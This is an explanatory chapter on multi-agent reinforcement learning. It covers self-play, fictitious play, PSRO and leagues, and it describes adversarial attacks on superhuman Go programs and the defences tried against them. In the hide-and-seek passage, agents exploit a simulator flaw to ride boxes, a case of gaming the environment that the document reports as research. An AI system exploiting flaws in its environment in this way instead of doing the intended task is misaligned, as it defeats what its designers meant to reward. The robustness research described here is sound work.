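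The counterfactuals are also computed with the current teammates. In a corridor where the other walker always steps left, the difference reward, COMA and C3 all correctly credit the matching step, and a less noisy signal only helps the agent learn that convention faster. A direct test would be to train teams with different credit methods to the same training return, then compare their cross-play scores.

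## How competition produces a training signal from wins and losses

Credit assignment can only divide up the information that a reward contains. When the reward is a win or a loss, how much information it contains depends on the opponent. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster loses every game, so the results can't help them tell a good opening from a bad one. Against another beginner, they win a few more games when they use a better opening.

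### The information in one result

If a player wins with probability $p$ and there are no draws, one result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit at a win rate of 50 per cent, 0.29 bits at 95 per cent and 0.08 bits at 99 per cent. For a player that always wins it is zero, and so is the policy gradient with a good baseline, because every return equals the baseline.

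These figures are upper limits on what a player can learn about its own play. If two people bet on coin tosses, each result provides one bit of information but shows nothing about either person's skill.

For games of skill, the Elo rating system can be used to estimate how many more games it takes to detect an improvement against a weaker opponent than against an equal one. It predicts that a player rated $d$ points above its opponent wins with probability $p = 1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. A small gain in rating therefore raises the win rate in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 between equals and 0.0475 for a player that already wins 95 per cent of its games. Results at 95 per cent are also less noisy, which makes up for part of the difference, but detecting the same improvement still takes about five times as many games.

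DeepMind's researchers used this idea to choose players for training games in the video game Quake III. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, gave each candidate a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6},$$

where $p$ is the agent's estimated chance of beating that candidate. One that it beats 95 per cent of the time gets about a thirty-eighth of the weight of an equal.

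### The self-play loop

In self-play, a program supplies its own equal opponent. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, lists self-play among the methods behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, when experts thought play at that level was at least ten years away. In its basic form the loop has five steps:

1. Start with a policy that acts at random, and save a copy.
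2. Freeze the saved copy and use it as the opponent.
3. Play a batch of games, and record the learner's observations and actions and the result of each game.
4. Compute advantages from the results and update the learner with the policy gradient.
5. Save the new policy and return to step 2.

Suppose each pass through the loop raises the learner's win rate against the frozen copy from 50 to 55 per cent. The next frozen copy includes that improvement, so the win rate drops back to 50 per cent and the learner has to improve again to win more than half its games. A win rate of 55 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. If the gains add up, the policy after 100 passes is about 3,500 points stronger than the first one and almost never loses to it, although its win rate in training never rose above 55 per cent.

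An opponent of the learner's own level provides the right difficulty at every stage, which Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) call a natural curriculum in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Win rates stay near 50 per cent automatically only when both sides use the same policy. A game with different roles, such as penalty taker and goalkeeper, needs two policies, and their win rates can drift far from 50 per cent. When Bansal and colleagues raced two simulated four-legged robots that learned separately, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered.

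### Why beating the latest copy is not enough

Beating the previous policy doesn't always make a policy stronger overall. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the best response to a policy that always plays rock is to always play paper. The best response to that is to always play scissors, and the best response to always playing scissors is to always play rock. Each policy beats the one before it in every game, yet the fourth is the same as the first. Exploitability stays at 1 because each policy loses every game to its best response.

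A game is non-transitive if strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Rock-paper-scissors is purely non-transitive. Most games also have skills that help against every opponent, such as staying upright in a wrestling match, so a learner can improve at these skills while cycling among strategies like A, B and C. Its win rate against its latest copy looks the same whether it is improving or cycling.

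### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the average of all past ones. In each round the learner finds the best response to the whole history and adds it to that history.

In rock-paper-scissors, the history starts with one rock, and the best response is paper. Against one rock and one paper, paper wins half the time and draws the other half, for an average score of 0.5, so the learner plays paper again. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors both average one third. If the learner breaks ties by switching to the new move, the sequence runs rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper.

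Those ten rounds contain four rocks, three papers and three scissors. The best response to this mixture earns only 0.1 a game. After 100 rounds the mixture is 34, 33 and 33, and the best response earns 0.01. The moves still cycle, but each move's share of the rounds approaches one third, which is the Nash equilibrium.

The latest policy is no less exploitable than earlier ones. To benefit from the average, a program has to pick one of its past policies at random before each game or train another network to imitate the mixture. Neural fictitious self-play, a deep-learning version from 2016, trains such a network.

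### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives equal weight to every past policy, including the useless ones from the start of training. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that calculates the weights from match results. They named it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. For a symmetric two-player game with a population of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, it works as follows:

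1. Play every pair of policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a move is a choice of policy, and solve it for a mixture $\sigma$ that gives each policy $\pi_k$ a weight $\sigma_k$.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture, to approximate the best response
$$\pi' = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k\, u(\pi, \pi_k),$$
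where $u(\pi,\pi_k)$ is the average payoff of $\pi$ against $\pi_k$.
4. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 1, where only its own matches are missing from the table.

Any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can do step 3, because the opponents are frozen. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the first best response is paper. The equilibrium of the table for rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No response earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the procedure stops.

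Several older methods differ from PSRO only in how they set the weights.

| Weights on past policies | Method |
|---|---|
| All on the latest | Iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
| Equal | Fictitious play |
| Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

A policy with zero equilibrium weight never appears as an opponent, so the learner gets no practice in the situations that only this policy creates. This is a drawback for learners that have to cope with unfamiliar opponents, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy in the population a minimum probability.

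PSRO also takes a lot of computation. Each new policy may have to relearn the basics from scratch, and with $n$ players and $K$ policies each, the table has $K^n$ entries. Lanctot and colleagues wrote a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, that trains a fixed number of levels at the same time and doesn't store the table, but it uses slightly outdated opponents. Researchers are still working on the computation problem, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the simulated games.

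Lanctot and colleagues tested both versions on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards in which they could compute exploitability exactly. PSRO and its parallel version reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower level. Against a set of fixed opponents, however, the PSRO policies won more. Lanctot and colleagues think their policies had learned to recognise and punish flaws in weaker players that equilibrium play does not punish.

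### Leagues

PSRO finishes training one set of best responses before it starts the next. A league trains several policies at once and gives them different roles. The best-known example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AlphaStar's pool consisted of main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters.

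The main agents are the ones the designers want to use, and they train against the whole pool, including old snapshots. A main exploiter trains only to beat the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for weaknesses shared across the whole pool. When an exploiter finds a weakness, a snapshot of that exploiter joins the pool, and the main agents lose games to it until they learn to counter it.

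Leagues often select opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours past policies that still beat the learner. The learner plays few games against policies it always beats, because those results carry no information. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) describes a small league of this kind. The learner plays 16 games at a time against a strong existing program or its own snapshots, which it saves every 200 updates. Another 40 games run against scripted bots, whose mix changes over five phases of training.

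Ding compared a league with PSRO, fictitious self-play and two forms of independent learning in a fighting game where both players control the same character. Each side's league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The league and PSRO reached clearly higher Elo ratings than the rest, and the independent learners did worst. But the league trained for about 700 million steps and PSRO for about 250 million, so the ranking doesn't show which method would do better with the same amount of computing.

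### What theory promises

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the average policy of fictitious play approaches a Nash equilibrium. PSRO with equilibrium weights and exact best responses reaches one after a finite number of rounds. For example, a symmetric game has value 0, so no policy in the population earns more than 0 against the population's equilibrium mixture. A best response that earns more than 0 must therefore be new, and PSRO adds it to the population. The game has only finitely many policies to add, so the best response must eventually earn 0. At that point no policy can exploit the mixture, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

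The proof sets no useful limit on how long this takes. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the procedure may have to go through every policy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, and Go and StarCraft have far too many policies for that. When a neural network learns the best responses, they are also only approximate, so its failure to beat the mixture is weak evidence that the mixture is close to equilibrium. Go programs that beat the best human players have lost to opponents trained to attack them.

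With three players the guarantee fails even in a zero-sum game, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone, and two players can change together. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, each averages 0 and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two of them switch to always showing heads, the third, who still tosses a coin, pays 2 half the time and so loses 1 a round on average.

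Outside zero-sum games, averaging can cause harm. In the corridor from the first section, if two walkers each draw a policy at random from a population split equally between "both left" and "both right", they collide half the time. Fictitious play still reaches an equilibrium in common-payoff games, but not necessarily a good one. In other general-sum games it can cycle forever, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964. Solving the payoff table also becomes harder. Lanctot and colleagues note that two-player zero-sum games can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the table, while the general-sum problem is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems in that class.

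A training method can help even in a game that no theorem covers. Lanctot and colleagues also used laser tag, which isn't zero-sum because an agent earns a point for tagging another and the tagged agent loses none. When independent learners played with an agent from a different training run, they earned 34 per cent less on a small map and 72 per cent less on a larger one. Training with deep cognitive hierarchies cut these drops to 5.5 and 15 per cent.

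### Wrestlers and sumo

Between 2017 and 2019, four projects at OpenAI and DeepMind tested how much agents with simulated bodies or a first-person view could learn from competition. Bansal and colleagues, at OpenAI, built four one-on-one games for a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged humanoid. In sumo, an agent had to knock the other over or push it out of the ring. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. Both received −1,000 for a draw, so the game was not strictly zero-sum.

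Two untrained humanoids simply fall over, and neither learns anything from that. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with an additional reward $s_t$ at every step, for things like standing and moving towards the centre, and faded it out:

$$r_t = \alpha_t\, s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\, \mathbb{1}[t=T]\, R$$

Here $R$ is the result at the final step $T$, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at that step and 0 before it, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. Agents that kept the extra reward throughout learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and lost to agents trained mostly on results. The winners learned to charge, hold a stable stance and step aside at the edge of the ring, none of which was rewarded directly.

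The choice of opponents made a large difference. Bansal and colleagues trained four sumo agents of each body type, each drawing opponents from a different part of its own history, and then had the four play each other. The table gives their average win rates, which have low totals because some matches were draws.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 25% | 34% |
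| Latest fifth of the history | 40% | 36% |
| Latest half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training against the latest copy gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that sampling opponents from the whole training history works well for the ant because even an untrained ant is a reasonable opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. A sure win provides almost no information, so sampling from all past opponents wastes games if many of them are that weak.

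Agents that trained for a very long time also adapted too closely to their opponent and did badly against agents from other runs. Training three policies together against one another produced a humanoid that beat the best of three separately trained ones, but it made little difference for the ant.

To test the skills outside wrestling, Bansal and colleagues put a sumo agent alone in the ring, set its observations of the opponent to zero and pushed it with gusts of wind. At the weakest force, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. At the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. Neither agent had trained with wind, so the sumo agent's balance carried over to a new situation. But sumo training involves being pushed, and a walker trained with random shoves might have done as well without an opponent. All the opponents in the study came from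 the same training method, and none was human.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used a game with one to three hiders and one to three seekers. During the first 40 per cent of each episode, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. After that, each hider received 1 at every step if all the hiders were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and each seeker received the opposite. The agents therefore received rewards often, but each team shared the same reward, and none of it was given for using the boxes and ramps in the environment.

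At first the hiders only ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using a ramp, and after 10 million more, the hiders responded by locking the ramps far away. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers discovered that they could climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it, because the simulator let an agent push itself forward without touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building a shelter.

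Each strategy changed the problem for the other team, as the natural curriculum argument predicts. The sequence also depended on random variation in rooms and objects, since fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues reduced it. The box-riding trick shows that competition rewards exploiting a simulator's flaws as readily as learning useful skills.

Baker and colleagues could not tell from rewards whether their hide-and-seek agents were still improving, so they measured transfer. They trained the agents further on five new tasks in the same simulator and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents previously rewarded for reaching new states. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and performed better by the end on three tasks: returning to the start after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. The margins were small. On counting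 hidden boxes, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore, and on building a shelter around an object, they learned more slowly than the agents that started from scratch.

The last result is the most surprising because the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too entangled for further training to separate and reuse, and that the gains on the other tasks came from a better representation of what the agents saw. All five tests allowed further training and used familiar objects, and none involved unfamiliar hiders or seekers.

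### Soccer

Teamwork can also arise from competition between teams. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained 32 agents with simple simulated bodies to play two-against-two soccer. They drew teammates and opponents at random from the population, and a match ended at the first goal. Besides the rewards for goals, agents could earn small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal.

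Neither of these extra rewards favours teamwork, and the first encourages both players to chase the ball. Liu and colleagues used match results to select the reward weights instead of tuning them by hand. An agent whose expected win rate against another fell below 47 per cent could copy the stronger agent's network and reward weights, then change the reward weights slightly at random. The weight on running to the ball fell quickly, and the agents put more emphasis on goals far in the future.

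Their behaviour changed in the same direction. Early on, teammates crowded around the ball, but later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as long interceptions. Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of a scene with two opponents in front of the player with the ball and a free teammate on one side, running 100 trials of each. Between an early snapshot and a late one, completed passes rose from 0 to 76 in the first version and from 31 to 56 in the second. Interceptions fell from 100 to 24 in the first and from 90 to 27 in the second.

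Liu and colleagues evaluated their agents against ten teams from earlier training runs of various kinds. Three of these teams formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. The Elo ratings, which give each team one number, ranked B first and A fifth and predicted that B would beat A 62 per cent of the time. Cycles therefore occur in physical games too, and a single rating can hide them. *ShuttleArena* (2026) found a milder case in simulated badminton, where later snapshots of an agent usually but not always beat earlier ones. In that game, training against a wider range of opponents delayed the point at which progress seemed to stop.

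The outside teams tested the agents against new opponents. Agents whose policies had memory did somewhat worse against these teams than agents without memory, and Liu and colleagues suggest that memory let the agents adapt too closely to the habits of their own population. The test pitch had a fixed size within the range used in training, and no humans took part.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues went further in testing new conditions. Their agents played Quake III Arena Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the game points. Thirty agents trained together in two-against-two games on randomly generated maps. A game lasted five minutes, or 4,500 actions per player, and each agent played about 450,000 games. At 1 bit per result, one agent's wins and losses contain at most 56 kilobytes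 of information.

A self-play agent that received only the final result learned nothing. The successful agents had an internal reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged by an opponent. At the lower level of training, each agent used reinforcement learning to maximise its internal rewards. At the upper level, the system periodically compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning, and the weaker one copied the stronger one's network and internal rewards, sometimes with changes of 20 per cent up or down. The system therefore needed wins and losses only to identify better agents, not to identify good actions. During training, the weight on picking up the flag fell and the weight on tagging opponents doubled.

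Agents that used the game's standard points instead of evolved rewards stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players. The full agents won more often than humans on maps new to both, and a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents also coped with human teammates and with map and team sizes not used in training.

The agents had an advantage partly because they reacted faster and shot more accurately. They responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80 per cent of their shots, compared with 48 for humans. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents still had a higher win rate than humans, so aim alone doesn't explain the result.

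One test removed the opponents and counted how many flags two agents could fetch together. The agents fetched 37 per match without having practiced the task, compared with 44 for agents trained on it and 9 for self-play agents that had used the standard points. Much of the navigation and cooperation learned in competition therefore still worked without an opponent.

Two professional games testers exposed the agents' limits when they were free to study them. On one complicated map that was not part of training, the testers could win consistently after six hours. They had mapped the routes the agents used most and avoided them, while the agents, which were no longer learning, kept using the same routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of the time, even after twelve hours of practice in total. The agents could handle a new map or a new human opponent, but not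 an opponent who could prepare for a fixed policy. All these tests used variants of the same game, so they don't show whether the agents' skills would transfer to a different one.

### Later work

Researchers have more recently asked whether a population is necessary. Rewarding unpredictable play, a form of regularisation, can also stop the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. With a bonus of suitable strength, the best response to the latest copy becomes a mixture in which each move's probability is proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the move's average payoff against that copy. Starting from a policy that always plays rock, the next one plays paper 67 per cent of the time, rock 24 per cent and scissors 9 per cent. The exploitability of successive policies is 1, 0.42, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09, so the policy spirals in towards the equilibrium without any memory of past opponents. If the bonus is too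 small, the cycle continues, and in most games the bonus also moves the end point slightly away from the equilibrium.

According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a single regularised learner has reached superhuman play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. OpenAI's 2019 Dota 2 program relied on a mix of current and past opponents and on detailed hand-designed rewards. By contrast, the Generals.io paper claims superhuman play in another strategy game for an agent that trains only against its current self and gets a reward only at the end of each game. If such results hold up more widely, leagues may be only one of several remedies for cycling. However, superhuman results against people do not measure exploitability, as the experience with Go shows.

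Language models can now write the competing policies as programs. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes Digital Red Queen, a system in which a language model writes short programs that compete to survive in a simulated computer's memory. Each new program competes against all earlier champions, much as in fictitious play. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies the same idea to PSRO, using a language model to generate new policies as programs that people can read. Other researchers train language models themselves by self-play, mostly hoping that the skills will carry over to tasks outside the game.

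## Why strong self-play agents can lose to weak opponents

Go programs trained by self-play are far stronger than any human, yet they have lost to opponents that a beginner can beat. This is surprising because a self-play agent spends its whole training against a copy of itself that is trying to beat it. The copy should exploit any mistake, and training should then correct it. Idealised versions of self-play do converge to an unexploitable equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

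These opponents are adversarial policies, trained to make one particular agent play badly. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such policies against simulated humanoids from Bansal and colleagues' self-play experiments. Those humanoids were well below human ability, which may be why they were vulnerable. Go programs let researchers test whether greater skill removes the problem.

### Average strength and the worst case

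Self-play improves an agent's play in the positions that two copies of it reach. Suppose a program always loses from a certain kind of position, which comes up in one self-play game in 100,000. Ten million games contain only about 100 examples, and perfect play in those positions would change the result of at most 0.001 per cent of games, so the mistake barely affects the program's average strength in self-play. But an opponent who can steer every game into such a position will always win, which makes the program as exploitable as it can be.

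Two copies of a network also share its errors. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, neither side has a reason to attack or defend it. The group survives, so the result of the game doesn't expose the error. The convergence proofs don't rule this out, because they assume exact best responses.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It learns by self-play, and its network both proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before moving, the program explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, and the amount of search is measured in visits. With no search, KataGo plays at the level of the top hundred European players, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

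Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could only make legal moves. During training, they could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

In the training method, called victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves because its aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. During tree search, the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A self-play program would use its own network, but that would be a mistake here because the adversary's opponent is not a copy of itself.

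An untrained adversary loses almost every game against KataGo, so it learns almost nothing from the results. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict other things, such as who will own each point on the board, which it can learn from lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum in which the adversary started against an early saved version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After the strongest version, they increased the amount of search KataGo used.

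The first adversary won by leaving stray stones on the board and getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones can stop a player from scoring territory that a human would count as theirs. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, but KataGo won only 1.2 per cent of these games. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search and took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

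Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they trained a new adversary against it, however, they got a different and much stronger attack, which also worked on the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
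| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it improves slowly, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. In five harder positions, from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

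### How the cyclic attack works

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are called liberties. The attack goes roughly as follows:

1. The adversary places a small group in one part of the board, where it looks certain to die.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
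3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It takes the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary started building the small group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved its stones at any point before move 189. In such games, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Humans can easily defend against the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

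To check that the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by one or two stones, enough to break the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local procedure that doesn't work for larger groups. For example, a procedure that passes liberty counts from stone to stone might count the same liberties twice when the stones form a ring.

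### Beginners beat the adversary, and experts can copy it

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat it. The public then played it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it was ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. So a beginner can beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats every professional. Games like Go were expected to have fewer such cycles as players get stronger.

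People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

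The adversary transfers less well. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted its new opponent's moves. Pelrine could adjust to a new opponent, and he beat Leela Zero too.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. After further training, a modified adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack.

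In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary further to beat the new KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18 per cent of KataGo's training, and self-play made up the rest. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

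They tested each defence by training new adversaries against the finished program. The table gives the results, with the adversary always using 600 visits. The last column counts all the compute used to train the adversary, including the compute for the earlier adversaries it started from.

| Defended program | Its visits | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of the program's |
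|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round loop | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

For comparison, a copy of the program would take as much computing to train as the program itself and would win half the games. Most of the adversaries come close to that win rate or exceed it with a small fraction of the computing. The transformer is an exception because the original adversary had already taken about four times as much computing as the transformer did. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less computing than training the transformer itself.

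Each defence worked against attacks that the program had already seen. In the nine-round loop, the final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and the final adversary beat all the earlier KataGos, so the two sides weren't just cycling through the same strategies. But the defence made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the original version beat the final one in 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits each. More search worked well against one new adversary, whose win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096.

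Convolutions can't be the only cause of the weakness, because a transformer program trained only on its own games has it too. The original adversary, which had not trained against this program, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. With 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans, or just short of superhuman according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website.

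Almost all the successful attacks were cyclic, with rings of different shapes and sizes. The one exception was the "gift" attack, which produced the 91 per cent in the first row. In this attack, KataGo gives the adversary two stones and plays as if it could capture one back. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position, and by then the adversary has revived a group that looked dead.

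### Searching for a football team's mistakes

Each of these adversaries settles on one kind of attack, so finding more weaknesses this way means training more adversaries. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) proposed MADRID, a search that needs less compute and collects many different failures. They tested it on TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to control ten players of an eleven-a-side team in a football simulator.

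The search varies the starting positions of the players and the ball. A starting position $\theta$ from which TiZero concedes isn't necessarily evidence of a mistake, since nobody can defend an open goal against three attackers. MADRID therefore estimates regret, the difference between the best achievable result and TiZero's:

$$\text{regret}(\theta) \approx V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

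Here $\pi_T$ is TiZero, $\pi_R$ is a reference policy, and $V^\theta(\pi_A,\pi_B)$ is the average result for $\pi_A$ against $\pi_B$. A game ends after 128 steps or at the first goal, and counts as 1 if $\pi_A$ scores, −1 if $\pi_B$ scores and 0 if nobody does. The best possible policy might do better than the reference, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling noise.

The references were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted bots. For each reference, MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and keeps one starting position per cell, assigned by the ball's location. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and estimates the regret from four repetitions. It stores the new position if its cell is empty or holds a position with lower regret. The grid makes the search cover the whole pitch instead of returning to the same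 weakness.

From random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the references on average. From about 90 per cent of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and found several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside.
- It shot into its own goal without any pressure.
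- It shot from narrow angles when a few steps towards the centre would have opened up the goal.
- It kept the ball when a teammate was in a better position to score.
- Its defenders, who always sprint, failed to tackle an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

Some of these positions may never occur in a match, because MADRID can put players anywhere, whereas the Go adversaries had to reach their positions by legal play. The search also keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, so the regret recorded for a single cell may be too high. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the approach could work beyond football. The designer would still have to choose which features of a situation define the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues left training TiZero on the failures to future work. The Go results suggest that such training would fix those failures but might not fix similar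 ones.

### Why the weaknesses persist

Wu thinks the main problem is a lack of examples. In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, he writes that self-play covers ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but rings of stones are rare, and the network's skill in ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them. Rings also vary in size, liberties, the state of the group inside and many other ways, which creates an enormous number of combinations. An adversary needs only one that works, and once KataGo learns to handle it, the next adversary finds another.

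This fits the results of the nine-round loop but doesn't fully explain the gift attack. According to Wu, the shape used in the attack is reasonably common in real games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe, which is nearly always true. More games in which the shape is safe would only reinforce this, so the training data needs to include games that the superko rule decides.

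Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, since copies of one program may not explore enough. A later experiment suggests that self-play isn't the only cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong humans, then had each play the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack beat the convolutional network in 70 per cent of games, even though that network had never played against itself. Perhaps games between strong humans also contain too few rings for a network to learn from.

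The second network combined convolutions with transformer layers, and the attack succeeded against it in only 24 per cent of games. Architecture therefore affects how vulnerable a program is, even though switching to a transformer didn't protect Tseng and colleagues' program. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. KataGo's first defence also looked good against the old adversary, so the 24 per cent may be a poor guide to how the network would do against a new one.

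Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences need to generalise efficiently and training needs more diversity. Progress on either would reduce the need for the other. For example, a program that could learn about all rings from a few examples wouldn't need to train on many attacks. Diversity currently requires a lot of computing, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them in the nine-round loop. They suggest attack methods that need less computing, as well as PSRO and the regularised self-play used to master Stratego, but they tested none of these.

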